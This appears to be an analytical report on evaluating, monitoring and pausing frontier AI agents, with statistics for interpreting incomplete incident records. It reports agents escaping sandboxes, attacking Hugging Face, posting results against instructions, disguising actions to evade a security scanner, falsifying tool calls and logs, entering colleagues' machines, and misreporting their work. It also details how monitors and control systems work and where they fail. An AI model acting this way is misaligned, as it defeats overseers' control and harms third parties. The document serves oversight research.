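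Simulations of ordinary office work are harder to build. Anthropic struggled to reproduce long sessions on networked computers when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Connecting a test to real services can make it more realistic but also makes it more dangerous. ExploitGym gave persistent agents very hard tasks in an environment that depended on OpenAI's real research infrastructure, and the agents broke out and attacked another company. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors at the time but did not run them on these evaluations. A long test of a capable agent needs many of the same safeguards as internal deployment.

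Training produces many more trajectories than a test suite, and developers can search them for warning signs. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack, it found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

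These trends were visible in records from before the attack, but OpenAI found them with monitors it had improved afterwards, when it knew what to look for. It might have found less with the monitors it had in the spring.

### Incident-derived evaluations

An incident-derived evaluation starts from a failure in real use. The developer works out which conditions led to the failure, recreates them in a test with varied details, and runs new versions of the model through it. Suppose an agent published results that its user had told it to keep inside the company. The developer might give the tested agent a similar instruction at the start, assign it hours of other work, and then give it a chance to post publicly. A short test in which that chance came right after the instruction would not show whether the agent remembered the instruction over a long run.

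OpenAI built tests of this kind after it paused its long-running model. It argues that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks and their length resemble real use. It also reports that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour when staff resumed using it. Comparing test results with later behaviour is the right check. But OpenAI doesn't give failure counts from before or after the pause, and it added monitoring and user controls in between, so outsiders can't tell how well the tests predicted the improvement.

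After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it runs. The same model can therefore appear dangerous or fairly safe depending on the set-up, so a developer assessing internal use has to test the one its staff will have. That set-up may differ from both ChatGPT and the stripped-down research version.

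A ratio also does not show how much risk remains. Falls from 50% to 0.5% and from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but the first leaves one failure in every 200 runs and the second leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates.

The method's biggest limitation is that a failure has to happen first. The resulting test is good at checking whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but the next problem may be different. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble the one in July.

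### Replay of recorded runs

Developers use replay in two ways. They rebuild the environment of an earlier failure and let the model act again, as OpenAI did before it restored access to its long-running model. They also run a monitor on the recorded activity and note when it would have raised an alarm. This second method tests only the monitor, because the model makes no new decisions.

OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its current monitoring system and published the results on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

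NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes the stages of the system. In staff Codex sessions and frontier training runs, a reviewer model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can run code to check the evidence. On sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

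If a turn lasts for hours and the agent does not need to summarise its work, these checks might not review an early unwanted action until long after it happens. OpenAI is moving towards checking Codex sessions and frontier training at least every 30 minutes.

The October result is good evidence that the current system would detect this particular attack, but weaker evidence that it would detect a new one. In August, OpenAI said it had used its investigation's findings to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. The replay therefore tested the monitors on behaviour that OpenAI had already improved them to detect. Diario TI adds that OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

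The 30-hour margin also depends on which events count as the escape and the breach. According to OpenAI's August timeline, agents regained internet access on 8 July and ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, more than two days later. So the October figure must be a cautious minimum or refer to other events. Agents had also reached the internet without permission as early as 26 May, during training.

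An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the real incident, a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An internal team saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this activity was. A replay can't show whether staff would have understood the new alert better.

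A live incident in September gives a better idea of how OpenAI responds to alerts. A model in training reached the internet through a gap in network restrictions. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mint reports that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert. A response that fast would have left more than a day to spare in the replayed attack, but agents can do a lot of damage in two and a half hours if they already have access to valuable systems.

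OpenAI also tests its monitors in other ways, including simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. Audits are particularly useful because they can reveal failures that nobody chose in advance to test for. The monitoring system also sends a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage classifiers consider harmless for further review, although Codex sessions and frontier training runs go straight to the reviewer.

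### Models that recognise a test

All these tests are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. In a post on its alignment research site, OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's own o3, both released in 2025. It also warns that greater awareness in future models could help them get around oversight during internal deployment.

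The usual concern is that a model will behave better during a test than in deployment. Suppose a model would fail in 1% of runs if it never suspected a test, so that a developer would expect five failures in 500 runs. If the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests and never fails in those, the expected number falls to 0.5, and the developer has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. Adding runs helps only if the model does not recognise some of them as tests.

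Counting how often a model mentions being tested will not fully correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In a few training episodes, Claude Mythos Preview worked out how a grader would score it without writing this down, although that finding does not show how often the model recognised alignment tests.

The Hugging Face attack shows that awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. Some agents read the paper and code behind ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check their method as well as their answer. Most already had the correct answer through cheating, but in many cases they kept trying to exploit Hugging Face for days because they thought the answer alone would not be enough. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method. An agent doing ordinary work for an employee would not have had this reason to continue, though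 it might have had others.

A developer therefore cannot assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is. Tests built from real incidents or staff sessions may be harder to recognise because they contain the untidy details of real work. Tracking how often a model recognises tests, as OpenAI proposed in September, would help a developer decide how much to trust a good result, though it would not show how the model behaves when it is unaware of a test.

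### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, test results have stopped at least one release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 to handle complex work with less human help, but it shelved the launch on 28 September. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less accurate than its predecessor in telling users what it had done.

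These two faults are especially serious together in a long-horizon agent. If an agent exceeds its permissions and then leaves this out of its final report, the user may have no reason to look for the problem.

The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is fully complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A developer therefore has to test both, because an agent that gave up at the first difficulty would do well on a test of scope but be of little use for long tasks, and one that never gave up might complete more work by ignoring its limits.

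This case is good evidence that tests can detect a decline between two versions of a model, and that a developer will sometimes act on the result at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the press accounts don't include failure rates or the length of the test runs. OpenAI may also have been more cautious than usual, because a different model had escaped its network restrictions on 20 September and the company had paused much of its work with its most capable systems. The same test results might not have stopped a launch six months earlier.

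Jain also said that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard when it releases them to users. Staff may therefore have access to a model the company would not sell. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and to continue refining the underlying model, which will require its researchers to keep running it.

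## Pausing and restoring access: OpenAI's long-running model and later cases

When a developer finds a serious fault in a model its staff already use, it must decide whether to withdraw the model and, later, whether the repairs are good enough to bring it back. OpenAI described one such decision on 20 July 2026, in its post about the long-running model. It paused other parts of its work several times in the following months. The pauses differed in what they stopped and what had to happen before work resumed.

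### The model and its two published failures

The model was a general-purpose system designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before the post, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a plane with a given number of points. OpenAI says it limited and monitored the model's internal use, but doesn't say how many staff had access.

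The first failure happened while OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which are to open a pull request, a public proposal to change the code, on the website GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result. Earlier models had found no way out of the sandbox and had given up on that part of the task.

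OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, the first with 3,030 training steps and the last with 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus found the pull request, used the discovery and credited it. The leak did no obvious harm, and the contest probably benefited. But OpenAI could not take the information back, and could not have done so if the leak had contained a trade secret or somebody's personal data.

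In the second case, OpenAI gave the model a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. The model tried to recover those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to avoid detection by the scanner. It explained this openly to the user and in its chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model obtained the solutions.

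OpenAI presents these cases as lessons from internal deployment, but the first occurred during an evaluation and the second involved an evaluation system. Evaluation and internal deployment overlap, because a researcher who runs a benchmark on an unreleased model is also an employee using it for work. A developer can count the same run as either one, so the choice affects any later claim about how safe the deployment has been.

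### The pause and the four changes

OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model because of "incidents like these". The company does not say when the pause began, how long it lasted or how many incidents there were. The pull request has a public date, so if that incident helped cause the pause, outsiders can estimate the earliest it could have begun. The pause ended several weeks before 20 July.

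OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by helping it remember instructions over long runs. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including what the agent had done and where the monitor had intervened.

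The training was meant to make the model less likely to misbehave, while the monitor and the new user controls were meant to limit the damage if it still did. The monitor and controls depend heavily on the user, who can let a paused session continue after examining it. The user wants the task finished and may have hours of activity to read. A clearer display saves time, but it does not remove the temptation to let the agent continue without a careful review.

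### The replay and the return of access

To test the monitor, OpenAI rebuilt a "small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran it there again. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. According to OpenAI, all those they missed were of low severity, and it describes three:

- The model started a further agent session with a setting that relaxed the usual restrictions, although it could have done the job without that setting.
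- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, it logged in to other machines assigned to its user, and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- Faced with a number of stuck programs, it issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The last two did little damage partly because the attempts failed. An agent that tries to enter a colleague's machine without a good reason is misbehaving whether or not it gets in. OpenAI did not publish its severity scale. If it rated severity by outcome, the low ratings depend on the model's permissions, and the same conduct could become serious once the model had more access.

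After the replay, OpenAI decided it could restore limited internal access to "models with long-horizon capabilities". The plural suggests that the decision covered more than the Erdős model. On 20 July, several weeks later, the company reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since. The safeguards were deliberately conservative at first, and OpenAI had been adjusting them to interrupt users less often, so this record covers more than one version of the system.

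### What outsiders can check

The table sets out the main claims in the July post and the evidence for them.

| Claim | Figures or details given | What is missing | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model published a result against instructions | One pull request, an hour's search, six later records | The instruction itself and the transcript | The pull request, its date and the submissions that cite it |
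| The model tried to recover private solutions | None | Which evaluation, how many attempts, whether it succeeded | Nothing |
| Existing evaluations had not captured these failures | None | The evaluations and the model's scores | Nothing |
| Better memory kept the model aligned for longer | None | Length of runs, failure rates before and after | Nothing |
| Better results on incident-derived tests led to safer use | None | Test scores, failure counts in use | Nothing |
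| New safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions | A "small set" of environments | Number of environments and runs, actions caught and missed, false alarms | Nothing |
| All missed actions were of low severity | Three examples | Total missed, the severity scale, who applied it | Whether the three examples seem minor |
| No serious circumvention since access returned | "Several weeks" | Users, runs, hours, the meaning of "serious", number of lesser cases | Nothing |

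Only the pull request was public. Anyone who saw it on GitHub would have found a useful contribution, with no sign that the model was supposed to keep it on Slack or had escaped a sandbox to post it. OpenAI is the only source for those facts. But a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so OpenAI's account of what went wrong deserves more trust than its account of how well the repairs worked.

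"Considerably more" could describe an increase from two to five unwanted actions caught out of ten, which would still leave half of them uncaught, or an increase from 50 to 95 out of 100. The claim about serious circumvention is just as hard to interpret, because readers can't calculate a failure rate without the number of runs or hours. thezvi takes the claim as a sign that there had probably been circumventions OpenAI did not consider serious.

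The statement also covers only the deployment that OpenAI had restored. In the same month that OpenAI published the post, its agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations that the company ran with reduced safeguards. Those evaluations were outside the restored deployment, so the statement may have been accurate, but it didn't describe how OpenAI's other agents were behaving that month.

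The two episodes may have involved different models. OpenAI calls the model mainly responsible for the attack "Internal Model 1" and traces it to training runs that began in May and June. It does not say that this is the model that produced the Erdős result, which it had already announced by about late May.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the gap in supervision. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. OpenAI had learned from its long-running model that it needed to monitor whole trajectories, but it was not yet doing so everywhere capable agents could act.

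### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI says its experience with the long-running model supports iterative deployment, which means giving a few users access first, watching what happens, and widening access in stages. It reasons that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so some failures will appear only after people start using a model. If the developer limits and monitors that use, it can find the failures early, pause, and turn them into new tests and safeguards before more people get access. OpenAI still considers testing before deployment essential.

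The July case supports the first part of this argument well, since staff use revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. It gives less support to the idea that limited access contains early failures. Limiting the number of users does not limit how far one agent can reach, and this agent reached the public internet. Iterative deployment also works only if the developer notices the failure. A pull request on a public website is easy to find, but thezvi observes that escaped agents have mostly revealed themselves by reporting that they had finished a task, and that an agent that escaped for another reason might go unnoticed.

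The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour, but he thinks the company treated the symptoms. In his view, the model puts finishing its task above both its instructions and what its user obviously wants. He argues that better memory and closer monitoring reduce the number of incidents but leave that motivation unchanged, and that future models will be better at getting past the monitors. He writes that a developer that uses each round of deployment to patch the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". He does support monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that is already plausibly aligned.

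thezvi also asks why the earlier safeguards caught the behaviour only after the fact, and how the new ones will catch behaviour that nobody has anticipated. If such failures are frequent, he suggests, the right answer may be to treat the whole training run as a failure and start again, because further training could teach the model to hide its misalignment. He admits that this would be an extremely demanding standard, and for now an unreasonable one.

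The attempt to recover private solutions supports his view of the model's motives. Right after a scanner blocked it, the agent wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner, so forgetting an instruction is a poor explanation. Forgetting may explain more of the pull request case, where the model had two conflicting instructions, but it does not explain why the model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox.

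OpenAI reports that its training made the model behave better, and if the improvement was large, thezvi's criticism is much weaker. The best evidence would be how often the model *attempted* an unwanted action before and after the changes, but the published replay result concerns how many attempts the safeguards caught. If the model made 100 attempts both before and after the changes, and the share caught rose from 30% to 90%, the monitoring would have improved greatly without any improvement in the model's behavior.

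OpenAI accepted slower research when it paused the model, which counts in its favour. An employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, found it encouraging that the company had taken down a well-loved system for more testing despite the delay. His colleague Dean Ball argued that the answer to the risks of long-running agents is careful measurement, monitoring and transparency. The July post shows more transparency than careful measurement.

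### The pauses of July and August

The Hugging Face attack led to a much broader interruption. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Some types of work resumed under the new controls, but on 18 August a significant number had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

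OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. By then, early evidence suggested that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, which was a second reason for caution. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In its announcement ten days earlier, the company had not said how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders can't easily hold a developer to such conditions, because only the developer can decide when it has met them.

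Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn its long-running model from staff use, so the claim holds only if such use does not count as development. That distinction is not always clear at OpenAI, where researchers use existing models to build new ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries.

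### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, a model got past its network restrictions during an OpenAI training run. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitors did detect the model's access.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run failed to stop automatically. This left staff confused about whether to stop it, and two and a half hours passed before they did so by hand.

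OpenAI later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. This pause was broader than the one in August, which applied only to reinforcement learning, and its conditions were more specific. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

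According to Condon, OpenAI decided on the pause a few hours after it disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to, which resembles the pull request. In its own report, OpenAI gives the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause. The government incidents may also have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

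OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference (internal use of the trained models) on 1 October, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company's 11-day figure counts from 20 September, when it stopped the one affected run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, as Condon's account suggests, it lasted about six days.

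OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, more than three weeks after it happened. Anyone relying on the September announcement in mid-October could reasonably have thought the pause was still in force.

OpenAI says it had met both of its conditions. It added blocking controls at two independent layers and cut its training environments off from the live internet. For the red-teaming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open the possibility of difficult routes, which a very persistent agent is most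 likely to find.

Outsiders can check a small part of this. The exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. This shows that the red-teaming found at least one real weakness, but not that OpenAI repaired its own systems. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, had also found vulnerabilities inside OpenAI. The company told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

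OpenAI did not bring back the model that escaped and said it would not resume training it, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. By contrast, it had retrained its long-running model and returned it to staff some weeks before the July post. Abandoning a model is closer to the response thezvi had suggested that summer, at least for a single run. The incident also supports his doubt that correcting a model in training is enough to remove a tendency.

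The table compares OpenAI's pauses.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before 20 July | Escape from a sandbox and similar incidents | Internal deployment of the model | Not stated | None announced beforehand; access returned after a replay test |
| Research clusters, from July | Hugging Face attack | Frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied; some work was still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation for each type of work |
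| Reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | The attack and early evidence about Astra | Training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | The same | The run itself | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, with no stated threshold |
| Most capable models, September | Escape from network restrictions on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming |

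### Stopping a run within seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room to stop its research models faster. According to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, every research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If somebody has stopped the task, Control Room denies permission. The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the decision because the software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

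IT之家 notes that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own shutdown mechanisms. If Control Room fails or comes under attack, it blocks all requests until it is working again. According to The Insider, this rule already covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days. The company also checks for models running outside the system.

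The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the run. In September, most of the delay came before that, while staff were unsure what to do. Control Room can shorten this delay too, because the monitor that watches frontier training can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. But this makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one could interrupt a costly training run. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. It made a milder change of this kind when it adjusted the safeguards on its long-running model to interrupt staff less often.

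### Pauses at Anthropic and delayed releases

Anthropic also halted some of its work in the summer of 2026. It said in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based largely on interviews by Axios, adds that the company temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Anthropic told Axios that, to improve security, it had also delayed a stage of pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

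Exame does not report any restart conditions for these measures, so they are hard to compare with OpenAI's on that point. They applied to particular kinds of training and testing, so their scope was closer to that of OpenAI's August pause than its September pause, which also stopped the company's most capable models from using tools in internal work.

Staff may keep using a model while its release is delayed, even though companies sometimes describe the delay as a form of slowing down. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety head, Saachi Jain, said the company was committed to making the model safe both in its own testing and in users' hands (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). She did not announce a halt to internal use. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

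Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their newest unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests. Options under discussion in November included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and no longer training more advanced ones. Exame reports that neither company had adopted either option for the whole next generation of models. Keeping models in-house would protect the public from misuse by customers but leave the agents at work on the developer's own systems, and Anthropic told Axios that it does not remove the risks.

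## What incomplete trajectory data allow one to infer

In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model, but it did not say how many runs this covered. Companies' reports about internal agents often have gaps like this. A partial record can still support a conclusion about how often agents fail, but the conclusion depends on what is missing and why. Most of the methods for drawing such conclusions come from medicine and software engineering, where people regularly have to estimate unrecorded events.

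### Five kinds of incomplete record

| Gap | How it can arise | Effect on a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing runs | The company loses, deletes or withholds transcripts | The true failure rate may be higher or lower than the rate in the remaining runs |
| Missing parts of runs | A crash or reset erases some steps | A visible failure still counts, but a clean transcript does not prove a clean run |
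| Missing reasoning | The company removes or summarises the chain of thought | Readers can count unauthorised actions but often can't tell a mistake from deliberate evasion |
| Altered records | An agent changes a log or the output of a tool | A clean transcript is weak evidence, and the count of failures is probably too low |
| No stated number of runs | The company reports only that it saw no incidents | Readers can calculate neither a rate nor an upper limit |

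An investigation can face transcripts that are both incomplete and partly falsified. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July attack on Hugging Face. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified.

The importance of the missing reasoning depends on how failure is defined. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if the agent carried out at least one action that broke a safety rule. Its automated judge reads the request and the agent's visible actions but not its hidden reasoning, which is enough to apply that definition. The same evidence would not be enough to count attempts to deceive a user, because a false sentence in a final report could be a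 lie or a mistake.

Altered records are harder to handle than missing ones. A reader who knows which 70 of 1,000 transcripts an agent has altered can treat those 70 as missing, but a skilful alteration may leave no trace. The falsified tool calls that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, and the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to hide cheating from an automated scorer, so any undetected alterations would probably have made the transcripts show less cheating than took place.

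### Failures per run, per hour and per action

The choice of denominator for a failure rate can change which of two models looks safer. In this invented example, Model B spends much of its time waiting for training jobs to finish.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours per run | 1 | 20 |
| Actions per run | 100 | 250 |
| Failures | 10 | 50 |
| Failures per 100 runs | 1 | 5 |
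| Failures per 100 hours | 1 | 0.25 |
| Failures per 10,000 actions | 1 | 2 |

Model B fails five times as often as Model A per run, a quarter as often per hour and twice as often per action. A company could truthfully publish any of these comparisons. The most useful comparison would be failures per unit of finished work. If Model B completes in one run what takes Model A twenty, it has a quarter as many failures for the same output.

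The denominator also determines which calculation to use. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, recommends a binomial calculation when the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation when it is patient-years. For agents, the binomial calculation suits the share of runs that contain a failure, and the Poisson calculation suits failures per hour, since one run can contain several.

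A count of failed runs treats a run with one unauthorised action the same as a run with fifty. It may also omit attempts that a safeguard stopped. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, for example, excludes blocked actions.

### What a report of no failures can show

If each of n independent runs has the same chance p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

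(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives this result, which statisticians call the rule of three, in the same way. If there are no failures in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on p is about 0.1%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons claiming zero complications use the rule for series of more than 30 patients. For smaller series, the approximation is a little too high. For 20 trials, it gives 15% instead of the exact 13.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a more general formula for confidence levels other than 95%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

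Evaluators can also use the calculation to plan a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. That many trials may be feasible for short prompts, but hardly for runs that last days.

The upper bound on the failure rate p rises if the monitor misses failures. A monitor that catches half of them flags failures at a rate of p/2, so 3,000 runs without an alert put the upper bound on p at about 0.2%. In general, the bound is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of runs and d is the share of failures the monitor catches.

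Developers may not know the catch rate, d, precisely. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports 30 agent runs in which behavioural monitors caught one of three cases where an agent made up a figure. A catch rate of one third would raise the bound for 3,000 runs to 0.3%. But with only three cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 1% to 91%, so the bound could be anywhere from 0.11% to about 12%.

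The runs must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, analyses one result with no false alarms in two ways. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% if the result is counted as 20 components, but 5.4% if it is counted as 54 combinations of component and test condition. A developer's 3,000 runs might likewise be 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome, the developer has closer to 30 independent observations, and the bound is near 10%.

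Some statisticians object to relying on these bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using them to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. For example, a company might have 3,000 clean runs with an old set of safeguards and 300 with a new one. The bounds are 0.1% and 1%, but they differ only because the old set was tested more. If the company treated the bounds as estimates, it would keep the old safeguards even if it had good reason to think the new ones were better.

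A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what is already known, and updates it with the new data. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the upper bound is again close to 3/n. For a model that had recently escaped from a sandbox, a reasonable prior would put more weight on higher rates.

This is a good way for a company to make its own decisions, because it uses everything the company knows. It is less suitable for a public claim, because the company would choose the prior and outsiders might be unable to judge it, whereas anyone can check 3/n.

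A report of no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate unless it also gives the number of runs. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 10%, and zero in 30,000 with at most 0.01%. A period such as "several weeks" is no substitute for the number of runs, because staff could have started five or fifty thousand in that time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

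### Missing runs

If a company starts 1,000 runs, keeps transcripts of 900 and finds failures in 9, the observed failure rate is 1%. If none of the 100 missing runs failed, the rate for all 1,000 is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them failed, it is 109/1,000, or 10.9%. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about the missing runs.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of runs with missing data, here ten percentage points, however few failures the company finds. To bound a failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, a company can therefore lose the data from no more than one run in 1,000. The bounds also describe only these runs, so a prediction about the next thousand would need a further margin for chance.

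The upper bound works because each missing run can count as only one failed run. If the company counts individual failures instead, one missing run could contain dozens. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* similarly sets an upper limit on a medicine's risk by assuming no more than one adverse episode per exposure on average. That is almost certainly true of vaccinations but not of long treatments for serious illness. An agent run that lasts for days is more like the long treatment.

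Missing runs matter even more when the company reports no failures. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% do. If a company has clean transcripts for 990 of 1,000 runs, at most 1% of the runs failed. If it has only 100 clean transcripts, up to 90% could have failed.

The extremes are usually implausible, and knowing why runs are missing helps narrow the range. If a storage fault deleted transcripts at random, the best estimate in the original example stays at 1%. If the missing runs failed five times as often as the others, the overall rate would be 1.4%.

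Runs that crashed or stopped early are unlikely to be a random sample of all runs. The agent may have caused the crash, as some did in July while experimenting with ways to tamper with their records. A user or a safeguard may have stopped a run because the agent was misbehaving. Long runs are also more likely to hit a time or cost limit, and they give an agent more opportunities to fail. But if a run crashes in its first minute, the agent has had little time to fail.

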